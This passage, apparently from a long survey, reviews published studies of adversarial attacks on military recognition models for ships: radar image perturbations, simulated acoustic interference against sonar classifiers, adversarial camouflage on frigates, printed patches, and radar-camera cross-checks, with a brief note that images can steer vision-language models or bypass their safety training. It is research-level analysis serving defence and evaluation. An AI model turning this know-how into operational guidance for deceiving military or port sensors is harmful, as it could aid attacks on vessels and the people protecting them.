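| Zhang and colleagues, attack on ship detectors | Pixels | Ships |

The survey by Ruan and colleagues cites two earlier studies of ships, from 2020 and 2023, among dozens on vehicles and other targets. One reason for the imbalance is that testing an attack from many angles requires many images of the same object from all sides, and Lemeire and colleagues found that the other public radar collections, including one of ships, lack them.

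*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), the last study in the table and also from Fudan University, describes an attack on detectors rather than classifiers. The team computed a pattern to overlay on each ship in 100 test images, using full knowledge of the detector and of where the ships were. The detector's score, which combines how many ships it finds with how many of its detections are real, fell from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The share of missed ships rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image.

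The attack also worked on five other detectors, but all were from the same YOLO family, so it is unclear how well it would work on other designs. The title describes the attack as physically realisable, and the team suggests that a jammer could produce the same effect. However, the team tested only altered images, so the result shows that ship detectors are vulnerable to an intruder who can alter the image data, but not whether a ship carrying a jammer could fool them.

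Wickramasinghe and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between vehicles and ships, because they tested the same three networks against the same attack on radar images of both. They used images of five ship types from FUSAR-Ship, a public collection of radar images. If $A$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $R$ the accuracy under attack, the attack made a share $(A-R)/A$ of the correct answers wrong, assuming that it never corrected a wrong one.

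| Network | Vehicles: before and after | Share lost | Ships: before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% → 75.7% | 22% | 54.5% → 42.4% | 22% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% → 75.4% | 18% | 45.0% → 39.0% | 13% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% → 83.8% | 12% | 52.1% → 41.8% | 20% |

The share lost is the same for one network, lower on ships for another and higher for the third, so these figures give no reason to think that ship classifiers are generally easier or harder to fool with pixel changes. Normal accuracy differs much more. Without any attack, the networks classified only about half of the ships correctly, so an opponent would often benefit from a wrong label without doing anything.

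That low accuracy is partly due to the training data, which had 500 images of ships, against 2,747 of vehicles, and in which some types were much rarer than others. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Awais and colleagues list better results, such as 84% for four types of ship and 81% for six. They also describe a study that scored 94% on a measure combining missed and false labels, using images with 3-metre resolution.

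The comparison also leaves out differences that matter for physical attacks. An MSTAR pixel covers about 0.3 metres, so a 7-metre tank is about 23 pixels long, while a 100-metre ship spans about five resolution cells in a Sentinel-1 image. With so few cells, an added reflector could merge with the ship's own echo. A ship's echo is also much stronger than a tank's, so the same reflector would change the image less. A ship rolls and moves while the radar collects its echoes, which blurs the image, and it leaves behind anything that isn't attached to it. The fooling rates from *SAIPAS* are therefore a poor guide to a ship at sea, but they may be a better guide to a ship at a quay, which stays still with solid ground beside it.

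Networks may also depend on background differently at sea. Ship images come from many places, so a network can't memorise one background for each ship type. But tankers gather near oil terminals and fishing boats on fishing grounds, so a network can learn to associate a ship's type with the coast, quays or nearby traffic in the image. The vessel-mapping system of Paolo and colleagues deliberately uses a ship's surroundings in this way. This improves accuracy on ordinary ships but probably reduces it for a ship that goes where its type is not expected.

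Repeated images offer some protection that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. Awais and colleagues describe a network that received ten images of the same ship, taken at different times and angles, and learned to separate the types better than from single images. Suppose an added object fooled the classifier in 69.1% of images, as in *SAIPAS*, and each image were independent of the others. The chance of fooling it in all ten would be

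$$0.691^{10} \approx 0.025$$

In the other 97.5% of cases, at least one image would get the right label, and an analyst who saw the labels disagree would know to look more closely. Real images are not independent, because the same object may work from the same directions each time, so the protection would be weaker. A missile, or an analyst with only one satellite pass, would not have this protection.

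## Attacks on models that interpret sonar and ship noise

Many models that classify ship noise first turn the sound into an image, so that developers can reuse neural networks built for photographs. These networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as are the networks that read radar images. But an attacker at sea normally has to make a sound that travels through the water to the sensor, because they can't edit the image directly.

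### How a recording becomes a picture

The picture is a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and measures the energy of each piece at each frequency. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, use pieces of 50 milliseconds, each overlapping the next by half. For piece $m$ and frequency number $f$, it calculates a strength $X_m(f)$ and converts it to a level $D_m(f)$:

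$$X_m(f) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{n+mH}\, w_n\, e^{-2\pi i f n/N}, \qquad D_m(f) = 20\log_{10}\lvert X_m(f)\rvert$$

where $x$ is the recorded signal, $N$ the number of samples in a piece, $H$ the step from one piece to the next, and $w_n$ a weighting that fades each piece in and out. The logarithm gives decibels, so an increase of 10 means ten times the power.

Machinery running at a steady speed shows up as a line at a constant frequency. For example, a four-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a line at 8 Hz. Sonar analysts have long used such lines to work out a ship's speed and number of propeller shafts. Because the lines lie mostly at low frequencies, many developers use a Mel spectrogram, which shows low frequencies in more detail than high ones.

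Water and weather also change a ship's spectrogram. Xie and colleagues compare several recordings of one passenger ship, the *Minho Uno*. The high frequencies were weaker when the ship was further away and the water deeper, and a gentle breeze of about 13 km/h added vertical stripes. A classifier has to recognise the ship despite these differences.

### A simulated submarine

At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, asked whether a deceiver who can only make sounds could cause a network to miss a submarine. In their simulated scene, a submarine is near an underwater microphone and a separate source emits an interfering sound. The microphone receives

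$$s(t) = s_{\text{submarine}}(t) + s_{\text{interferer}}(t) + \eta(t)$$

where $\eta$ is background noise. The deceiver controls only the middle term, and only indirectly, because the simulation calculates how the sound changes on its way through the water. A network then classifies the spectrogram of $s$.

Bassett and colleagues simulated submarines as pure tones. They used 80 tones, labelling the lower 40 as submarines and the upper 40 as harmless. They took three networks that others had trained on 1.2 million photographs, retrained the final layers on 3,200 noisy spectrograms, and tested them on 800 new ones. The networks classified between 96% and 98% of the new spectrograms correctly without interference, but with interference two networks got every spectrogram wrong and the third got one right.

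In one case, interference lowered a network's confidence that a submarine was present from 99% to 0.01%, although the spectrograms with and without it looked almost the same. The submarine's line was still visible, so an operator, or a simple program that looks for low-frequency lines, would probably have found it. At sea, though, a quiet submarine may leave no line that a person can see. Half of the test sounds were harmless tones, and for those the interference made the network detect a submarine that wasn't there.

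Bassett and colleagues calculated a separate interfering sound for each test recording, taking into account the background noise in that recording, so the noise did not protect the network even though it changes from second to second. A real deceiver would have to transmit before knowing what the noise would be. The researchers did not design a sound that works in any noise, leaving that to future work, so the near-zero accuracies they report are for a deceiver who knows the noise exactly in advance.

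The scene is also much simpler than the sea. It is a two-dimensional square of water 100 metres across, less than the length of a large submarine, with no surface or seabed to reflect sound. Nothing moves, and each recording lasts one second. The deceiver knows the network and the position of the microphone exactly.

Exact positions could matter a great deal. Sound travels at about 1,525 metres per second in the simulation, so an error of one metre in the distance to the microphone changes the arrival time by

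$$\frac{1\ \text{m}}{1525\ \text{m/s}} \approx 0.66\ \text{ms}$$

which is about a quarter of a cycle for a 400 Hz tone. The study does not test how much error the attack could tolerate. It also uses only one microphone. With several sonobuoys, the two sounds would combine differently at each one, and a single interfering sound would have to fool the network at all of them.

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), an earlier study from China's National University of Defense Technology, used recordings of real ships from two public collections, ShipsEar and DeepShip. It altered the spectrograms directly and didn't test the attack through water. The strongest changes that were still hard to see cut the accuracy of its four networks from more than 90% to below 25% on ShipsEar, and from about 78% to below 20% on DeepShip. Small changes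 had less effect when the networks used a more compressed version of the spectrogram. Many of the errors on DeepShip were tankers labelled as cargo ships, which the networks tended to confuse anyway, so a fall in accuracy doesn't mean that an attacker could choose the label.

This second attack requires access to the files. Nobody seems to have publicly combined real ship noise with an attack that has to travel through water, or tried one at sea. Acoustic decoys have fooled sonar at sea since the Second World War, but they do so by producing a false target, not by exploiting the errors of a particular neural network.

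### Sonar images of the seabed

Active sonar can also produce images directly. A side-scan sonar, usually on an underwater vehicle or towed behind a ship, sends pulses to both sides and records the strength of the echo as it returns. Each pulse adds one line to an image of the seabed as the sonar moves forward. Survey teams use it to find pipelines, wrecks and mines.

An object on the seabed usually reflects strongly and casts a shadow where the pulse can't reach. If the sonar is at height $H$ above the seabed and the object has height $h$ and lies at a horizontal distance $R$, the length of the shadow is

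$$L = \frac{h\,R}{H-h}$$

An object 1 metre high and 20 metres away casts a 5-metre shadow when the sonar is 5 metres above the seabed, but only a 2.2-metre shadow when it is 10 metres above. A model that learned the longer shadow may not recognise the shorter one.

*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, a survey by Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), describes a pipeline detector that scored 98% on its training images but 15% on images taken at the same place with the same sonar on another date and at another altitude. Some of that gap is normal, since models nearly always do better on images they trained on, but a detector that scores 15% is of little use. The US Navy has worked on quickly retraining its mine-hunting models for such changes.

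The survey found few studies of deliberate attacks on sonar images, and these mostly alter images to train more robust models. For example, in *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that looks for harbour walls in side-scan images from the harbour of Leixões in Portugal. They searched for small image changes that made the detector fail, then retrained copies on three kinds of altered image: noise across the whole picture, darkened lines, and patches over the object. The darkened lines imitate a real fault, because in rough weather the sonar sometimes came out of the water and left black lines in the image.

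The table gives the share of labelled objects that each detector found and its number of false alarms on new, unaltered images.

| Conditions | Original | Retrained on noise | Retrained on dark lines | Retrained on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (148 images) | 82%, 76 false | 54%, 15 false | 53%, 24 false | 39%, 4 false |
| Windy, at the surface (98 images) | 59%, 28 false | 37%, 0 false | 36%, 0 false | 30%, 0 false |
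| Stormy (551 images) | 74%, 143 false | 53%, 32 false | 56%, 46 false | 42%, 18 false |

Retraining mostly made the detectors report fewer objects, real or not. Aubard and colleagues present the fall in false alarms as a sign of more reliable detection, but the retrained detectors also missed far more objects. In calm conditions, the share of missed objects rose from 18% to at least 46%, which would be a bad trade when the object is a mine. Average precision, a score that takes both kinds of error into account, rose by at most 0.08 and in one case fell slightly.

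Aubard and colleagues report that retraining improved resistance to attack by up to 1.85%, a figure that comes from the dark-line test. The original detector typically failed once an attacker could dim the chosen lines by 4.6%, and the retrained one at 6.4%. For noise across the whole image, the typical limit nearly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.4% of each pixel's brightness. These limits are still very small, and the true limits may be even lower, because the search for a successful attack stopped after two minutes and a longer one might have found smaller changes that worked.

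All of these attacks changed image files, so they are weak evidence of what an object placed on the seabed could do. Standard defences may also work poorly for underwater sound. The review *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that adversarial training needs realistic examples of attacks, which are hard to generate for underwater sound. Defences with a mathematical guarantee assume that the change to the input stays below a fixed size, but sound can change much more than that as it travels through the sea. The review also lists natural conditions that mislead models, such as bubbles in a ship's wake, which create false targets, and layers of water at different temperatures, which bend the path of the sound.

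### Unfamiliar ships

Many published accuracies for ship-noise models are too high. Elsborg and colleagues, for example, reported 96.63% on VTUAD, a public collection of one-second clips. The published split appears to assign clips to training and test data at random, so both sets can contain clips of the same ship, sometimes recorded seconds apart. A network can then score well by memorizing individual ships.

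*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, measured the effect of having the same ships in both training and test data. The researchers trained the same type of network on three collections, first dividing the data at random and then keeping each ship in only the training or the test set.

| Collection | Random division | No shared ships |
|---|---|---|
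| VTUAD (ships up to 4 km away) | 82–89% | 35–42% |
| DeepShip | 69–71% | 58–59% |
| UniqueShip, five classes | 78–83% | 62–67% |

The VTUAD result probably exaggerates the problem, because that version of the collection contains only five tankers and nine passenger ships, too few for a model to learn what ships of each type have in common. Hashemi and colleagues did not retest the model that Elsborg and colleagues built, so its accuracy on unseen ships is unknown, and the 96.63% figure can't be used to estimate it.

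UniqueShip is their own collection, with 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships in the Strait of Georgia. Its best score on unseen ships, 66.5%, is much more trustworthy. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%. The recordings are easier to classify than real traffic because they leave out every case where two ships were close to the microphone.

More data helps slowly. Doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of recording added about one. If that trend continued, going from 66.5% to 90% would take

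$$\frac{90 - 66.5}{2.5} \approx 9.4\ \text{doublings}, \qquad 3{,}175 \times 2^{9.4} \approx 2\ \text{million ships}$$

where 3,175 is the number of ships in the five-class set. That is several times the 367,000 vessels in the worldwide AIS data that Raymaker and colleagues searched. The trend may not hold over such a range, but it suggests that better accuracy will have to come from better methods as well as more recordings.

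Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95.13% on the DeepShip dataset. Their copy of the network reached 99.47% on its training data but 62.13% on new recordings. They could not say exactly why it fell short of the published figure, because the original paper left out some details. They tested on separate recordings but not separate ships, so some test ships had probably appeared in the training data, and accuracy on unfamiliar ships might be even lower. According to *ONCship* (2026), a larger network can't make up for training data from too narrow a range of acoustic conditions.

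Recognising an individual ship is harder still. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, tested whether a network could match a ship to its own earlier passage among recordings of 40 ships. The network ranked the right ship first 25% of the time, and an older method that compares machinery lines did so 26% of the time. Combining the two raised this to 35%. Duplicate recordings of the same passage had inflated the network's score by 16 to 21 points before Tyagi removed them. Tyagi concludes that such a system can give an analyst a shortlist but can't identify a ship by itself.

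### Distance, depth and speed

It is less clear how much of the error comes from distance and depth. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from a ship's details, whether the classifier would identify it correctly. Always answering "yes" was right 61.7% of the time. The second model was right only 61.8% of the time when given the distance, compared with 67.8% when given the ship's length and 72.5% when given both length and speed. However, all the ships were within 2 km of the microphone. Distance may matter much more beyond that, since the fall from about 94% to 84% that Elsborg and colleagues describe involved mixed distances of up to 4 km.

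The effect of depth is even less certain, because public recordings come from so few places. UniqueShip's two microphones were about 100 metres down in the same strait. ShipsEar has 90 recordings from water no more than 20 metres deep, 65 of them made less than 50 metres from the ship. Xie and colleagues used ShipsEar to train a network that identifies ships while discarding clues about distance, depth and wind. It reached 80.95% on 12 classes, but results from such shallow water can't show how a network would perform in the deep ocean, where navies also hunt submarines.

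### Which weakness is larger today

On the public evidence, these models seem more vulnerable to unfamiliar ships and conditions than to deliberate attacks. The best network on UniqueShip mislabels about one in three unseen ships from their real noise, with no one trying to deceive it. The attack through water has worked only on pure tones, in a simulation where the attacker knew everything. The models might misidentify an opponent's vessel without any attack if it is a new type or operates in waters missing from the training data.

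This is less certain for a navy. Naval models train on classified recordings, and detecting a submarine is a different task from telling a tanker from a cargo ship. In UniqueShip, the network recognised fairly easily when no ship was present, and most often confused cargo ships with tankers. The developer can also measure ordinary errors in advance by testing on unseen ships, but a deliberate attack could cause errors when they do most harm, and a test on ordinary traffic would not reveal it.

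The two weaknesses are also connected. The 2023 attack study split its recordings into five-second pieces and then divided these into training and test sets, apparently without keeping pieces of the same recording together. Its networks may therefore have learned to recognise particular recordings, and the attack may have disrupted this ability more than any ability to recognise ship types. Repeating the attack on networks that have to classify unseen ships would show whether it still works and how accurate those networks are without it.

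## Attacks on models that recognise ships in camera images

Photographs of ships are much easier to collect than recordings of ship noise, so camera models can learn from far more examples, but computed patterns can still fool them. These patterns exploit the errors of a neural network and may mean nothing to a person, whereas Norman Wilkinson designed dazzle paint to mislead a person at a periscope. In almost all published tests, researchers added the pattern to a photograph with software.

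### Frigates that a classifier took for civilian ships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) published the best-known series of tests on warships. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues trained a classifier to tell military ships from civilian ones, then trained a second network to produce patterns that would fool it when overlaid on parts of a warship. With these patterns, the classifier labelled frigates as civilian vessels.

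In this test the pattern's designers had full access to the classifier and used undamaged pictures. Two papers from 2020 each removed one of these advantages. In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020) found that the more they degraded the patterns, the less often the classifier was wrong. Losing contrast or resolution weakened the patterns more than added noise and clutter did, which matters at sea because distance and haze reduce contrast and resolution. Patterns that the team trained on degraded images held up better in its first tests.

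In the second paper, *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) tested whether a pattern built against one classifier would work on others. They trained seven classifiers on greyscale photographs from a ship-spotting website, three on a broad collection of 68,000 civilian and 25,000 military ships and four on a narrow one of 1,800 frigates and 1,800 cruise ships. Each classifier made at most three errors on 191 test photographs.

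The team tested its patterns on photographs of six frigates. As a control, it first covered the same areas with a checkerboard or pieces of cruise ships. Every classifier still confidently recognised the frigates as military, so any later errors were due to the computed pattern and not just to covering the hull.

The pattern built against a narrowly trained classifier fooled that classifier on five of the six frigates. It fooled a deeper network with the same training data on only one frigate, and had no effect on the three broadly trained classifiers. The pattern built against a broadly trained classifier easily fooled that classifier but had little effect on two deeper networks with the same training data. It worked better against one of the narrowly trained networks, which the team had not expected and could not explain.

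Six photographs are too few to rule out transfer. Even if a pattern fooled a classifier on none of six frigates, its true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

Løkken and colleagues also built one pattern against all four narrowly trained networks at once, aiming only to lower their confidence. Each network labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. This is good evidence that a single pattern can weaken several known models. The team didn't try the pattern on a fifth network, so it is unclear how well it would work on unknown models.

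All of these classifiers had only two possible answers, military or civilian, and their confidence in the two always added up to one. Anything that made a frigate look less military therefore made it look more civilian. A system with twenty ship types, or one that can answer "unknown", would not necessarily make the same mistake.

FFI softened the edges of its patterns to imitate paint, but none of the three papers reports painting a ship or even a model.

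### Patches seen from above

Drones and satellites collect more images than people can examine, so analysts often see only those a detector has selected. If the detector misses a ship, nobody may ever look at the image. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a small patch could make a detector miss aircraft on the ground. The Dutch research organisation TNO led the study, with a co-author from the Dutch defence ministry.

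Any object laid on an aircraft hides part of it, so the team compared each computed patch with a random-noise patch of the same size. The table gives the detector's average precision out of 100. The team counted the detections on the unaltered images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Patch | Share of the box around the aircraft | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
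| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch hid the aircraft almost completely, but random noise of the same size had about half as much effect. The small patch is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model, because noise of the same size had hardly any effect. A less colourful version of the small patch worked much less well. The team did not print any of the patches, but expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

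Five years later, *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reported a comparable test on ships. The test used HRSC2016, a public collection of 1,061 overhead images showing 2,976 ships, and three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each size.

| Patch built against | Medium model | Small model | Smallest model |
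|---|---|---|---|
| Medium model | 54.1 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| Small model | 34.5 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Smallest model | 31.3 | 41.9 | 58.0 |
| None (random noise) | 7.1 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

Patches built against one size of detector still worked on the other two 31% to 50% of the time, far more often than random noise did. The smallest model was about equally easy to fool with a patch built for either of the larger ones, which is a concern for drones because they may have to run small models on board. But all three detectors have the same basic design and were trained on the same images, so these figures probably overstate how well a patch would work on an unfamiliar detector.

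Liu and colleagues note that their success rates are lower than those for everyday objects. They attribute this to the size of ships, since a patch is too small by comparison to cover the features that the detector uses. They tested altered images but no printed patches.

### Printed patches outdoors

The closest outdoor evidence comes from cars. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches on or around three cars. They filmed at two sites, one from about 40 metres up and the other from a drone at about 60 metres. They then ran YOLOv3, an older detector, on 7,351 video frames. They had built the patches with full access to this detector.

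They measured success by comparing the detector's average confidence with and without the patch:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average confidence with the patch}}{\text{average confidence without it}}$$

The ratios ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. Whether a given ratio hides an object depends on the detector's reporting threshold. For example, if the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.8 and reports anything above 0.4, a ratio of 0.25 lowers the confidence to 0.2 and the car is not reported. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.6, so the detector still reports the car.

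A ranking of attacks based on altered images can be wrong in the field. In altered images, strips placed around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, and a patch on the roof reduced it by 73%. At the 40-metre site, the roof patch reduced the ratio to between 0.20 and 0.34, while the strips reduced it only to 0.43 and 0.75. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position and changes of viewpoint spoil the strips' effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

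Woo and Lee also report no control for the outdoor results, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the computed pattern and how much from covering the roof. In the altered images, a comparison patch on the roof without the pattern cut confidence by 29%.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared computed decals with ordinary decals of the same size, and found that the ordinary ones accounted for most of the effect on detectors. In simulated aerial images, computed decals made four detectors lose between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles, and ordinary decals between 1.1% and 4.9%. Networks that label every pixel were often easier to fool. Against one of these, the attack's success rate fell from 69% at simulated heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

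The team then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that imitated a flight at the simulated heights. The detector found the car in all 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. If the 21 pairs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13$$

which includes the 12% that the simulation had predicted. The pairs also show only seven different poses, so they are not fully independent. Counting each pose once would raise the limit to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating the result as a test of full-size vehicles outdoors.

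The study also helps explain why published pictures of such attacks often look more impressive than the average results. In one test, the attack succeeded on all 24 images when the team fitted a separate pattern to each, but a single printable pattern for every vehicle succeeded on only 42% of them. A ship's crew would need a single pattern, since it can't repaint the ship for each photograph.

Shrestha and colleagues cite other outdoor trials that also disagree. One team got patches on and near real cars to work against an overhead detector, while another found this much harder than earlier work had suggested. A ship would need a much larger patch. Woo and Lee's roof patch measured about one square metre, roughly an eighth of a car seen from above. Covering the same share of a 125-metre frigate would take more than 200 square metres, on a deck full of guns, launchers and antennas. No public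 experiment seems to have tried a computed pattern on a real ship.

### Are the patches easy to find?

A patch that hides a ship from one model may be easy to detect with another. Van Etten tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* at IQT, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies. He overlaid ten patches from published research on satellite images of airfields and trained a detector to find the patches instead of the aircraft. On 1,029 new images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed patches and false alarms.

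Van Etten asks whether something so easy to find counts as camouflage. But a conspicuous object can still be misidentified. FFI designed its patterns to give a frigate the wrong label, not to make it invisible, so they work if a system detects the striped frigate but records it as civilian.

This reply is much weaker when a person checks the results. The patch detector would pass the image to an analyst, who would see a frigate with strange panels on its hull. The patch would then draw attention to a ship that might otherwise have been one of thousands. Checking would also take little work. If the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary ship in a thousand, a scan of the roughly 63,300 vessels that the *Nature* study found present at any moment would produce about 63 false alarms.

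A missile that has to choose a target by itself can't identify a ship just by detecting an adversarial patch. The patch is evidence that someone is trying to deceive it, but an opponent could put the same pattern on a barge. The missile would have to use other evidence, such as the object's length or its infrared image.

Van Etten used the same ten patches for training and testing, so the score also applies only to patches the detector had already seen. An opponent would be unlikely to use a published patch. A better test would leave some patterns out of training and measure how many of them the detector finds. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable patterns are harder to detect than those in such tests because they contain less fine detail, but did not test this. The less colourful Dutch patch performed poorly, which suggests that making a patch less conspicuous may also make it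 less effective.

Woo and Lee suggest finding patches in video by looking for detections that change oddly from one frame to the next, since a pattern that hides a car from the model in some frames may fail in others.

### Shore cameras and disguised boats

Sea drones have made camera recognition more urgent for ports. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested whether a patch on the hull could stop a shore camera system from recognising a sea drone. He trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, only 261 of which showed hostile uncrewed boats. Without a patch, the detectors found 91% to 96% of these boats.

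The patches made the detectors miss a boat in 18% to 29% of attempts when the attacker had the model itself or another model from the same family. The rate fell to between 5% and 8% against a detector of a different design. These figures exclude boats that glare, blur or distance alone would have hidden. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so small differences between them mean little.

None of the 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as a harmless one. The Norwegian results, which seem to contradict this, came from a different task. FFI's classifiers had to choose between two labels, while these detectors could report no boat or choose among many types. The 420 attempts also reuse the same few dozen photographs. If only 35 attempts were independent, the true rate of relabelling could be as high as 8%. Reifschneider writes that the result does not show that relabelling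 is impossible.

All of these tests used altered images, but Reifschneider considers ordinary disguise a bigger threat than patches, because it requires no knowledge of the model and attackers have already used it. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with converted fishing boats, some carrying dummies made to look like a crew. A model could classify such a boat correctly by its appearance and still miss the threat.

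Radar helps with both problems. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, the boat still returns a radar echo, and an echo with no matching camera detection can trigger an alarm. A disguised boat passes that check because both sensors detect it, so Reifschneider compares the type of boat that the camera reports with the way the boat moves on radar. His software learns how fast harmless boats of each type usually approach a port and flags any boat that approaches unusually quickly for its reported type.

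He tested this by taking recorded tracks of real boats and replacing the last part with a simulated attack. For boats posing as pleasure craft and heading straight for the target at moderate speed, the check flagged about 95%, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Together, the two checks also flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. At that rate, a port that sees 200 pleasure craft on a summer's day would get about 25 false alarms. A boat can avoid both checks by approaching slowly, but this gives the defenders more time to identify it by other means.

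The tracks came from one week of American AIS data, used in place of radar. Real radar tracks are noisier and sometimes break off, and the software would also have to match each one to the right boat in the camera image. The percentages are useful for comparing the checks but do not predict how well each would perform in a harbour.

### Cameras on an uncrewed vessel

If an uncrewed vessel's camera system instead detects a ship that is not there, the vessel may change course to avoid it. Walter, Barrett and Tam studied this in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), using recordings from *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates off the English coast. The team had already published some of the first test cases for attacks on the AI of such vessels. Its 2023 paper, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous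 Systems*, describes a checklist used to find weaknesses in a real vessel's AI, including vulnerability to tampered training data and patches.

In the 2025 study, one model reads the camera image, a second the radar display and a third the AIS display. The system then checks whether the three agree that a contact exists, whether they put it in the same place, and whether its size matches. Each check raises or lowers the confidence of each of the three models by a fixed amount. For a model that starts with confidence $C_0$, the result is

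$$C_{\text{final}} = \min\Big(\max\Big(C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k,\; 0\Big),\; 1\Big)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the weight of check $k$, and $s_k$ is $+1$ if that model's contact passes the check and $-1$ if it fails. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1.

Computed patches made the camera model report false contacts with an average confidence of 0.50. Adversarial training reduced this confidence only to 0.43 and made the model slightly less accurate on normal images. Checking the false contacts against radar echoes and AIS reports reduced it to zero, because none matched.

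The score of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the developer chooses the weights. A contact that starts at 0.50 and fails three checks worth 0.2 each ends at zero whether it is a patch or a real boat. A small wooden or plastic boat without AIS may return only a weak radar echo, so the system could wrongly dismiss it. The checks made the system more accurate on average across 300 ordinary scenes, but that average does not show how accurate it was for such boats.

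The checks also worked less well when the attacker falsified several contacts at once, probably because false contacts on radar can confirm false reports on AIS. The average confidence fell from 0.71 to zero for a single false AIS or radar contact, but only from 0.80 to 0.69 for three and from 0.78 to 0.64 for five. Walter and colleagues, who report these figures, nevertheless argue that more contacts give the system more information to work with.

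Together, the Duke and Plymouth studies suggest what each kind of disagreement between camera and radar may mean.

| Camera | Radar | Possible deception | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ship | Echo | A pattern is hiding the ship | Glare, spray or distance |
| Ship | No echo | A patch is creating a false contact | A small boat with a weak echo |
| Harmless type | Echo, unusually fast approach | A disguised boat | A pleasure craft in a hurry |

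Ignoring every unconfirmed contact protects a system from false ships but leaves it vulnerable to hidden ones. Raising an alarm at every disagreement has the opposite effect, so a port under attack and a survey vessel avoiding collisions need different approaches.

### Vision-language models

Most of these tests used detectors and classifiers trained to recognise a fixed list of object types. Vision-language models are trained on images and text, and can answer questions about a picture. They may be harder to fool because they were trained on a far wider range of images and can describe a ship's features as well as name its type.

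The most relevant evidence comes from driving. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) compared vision-language models that its researchers had adapted to driving tasks with networks built for those tasks. Both kinds of model faced three attacks they had not seen in training, including camouflage designed to hide a vehicle from detectors. The vision-language models resisted the attacks better, but the comparison probably favours them because the attacks targeted the older, purpose-built networks. An attack designed against the vision-language models would be a harder test.

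Shrestha and colleagues found less reassuring results with CLIPSeg, an earlier model that marks the parts of an image described by a text prompt. Their computed decals made it lose between 42% and 56% of vehicles, but an ordinary cargo marking of the same size already made it lose between 33% and 37%, so the computed pattern added to what was mainly ordinary error. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it found vehicles too unreliably for the team to test the attack.

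One of their networks, a transformer, lost only 0.5% of vehicles when they first attacked it, because the attack was not working properly. After they fixed the attack, the loss rose to 5.9%. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor attack instead of a robust model, and the same doubt applies to the good results from driving.

Vision-language models have weaknesses of their own. According to the survey of earlier work in *InfraPatch* (2026), images built to deceive one model can also make others give answers the attacker chose, and text inside a picture can bypass a model's safety training. Many of these models reuse the same image-reading component, so a weakness or a repair in that component can affect all of them. Extra training of one such component made the models that use it more robust. *GeoThreat* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on vision-language models that interpret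 satellite and aerial images.

Most such evaluations alter the whole image file, so they don't show what paint or a printed panel could do. No one seems to have publicly tested a current vision-language model on a photograph of a warship carrying a computed pattern, so it is unknown whether such a model would also misclassify FFI's frigates as civilian.

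## How military AI is tested against deliberate deception

Researchers who fooled radar, sonar and camera models mostly did so by altering image files, and they mostly attacked models they had trained themselves. Armed forces have to find out whether an opponent could fool a system in service, and whether a defence would work against an opponent who had studied it. The best-documented attempts are American.

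### Defences that looked strong

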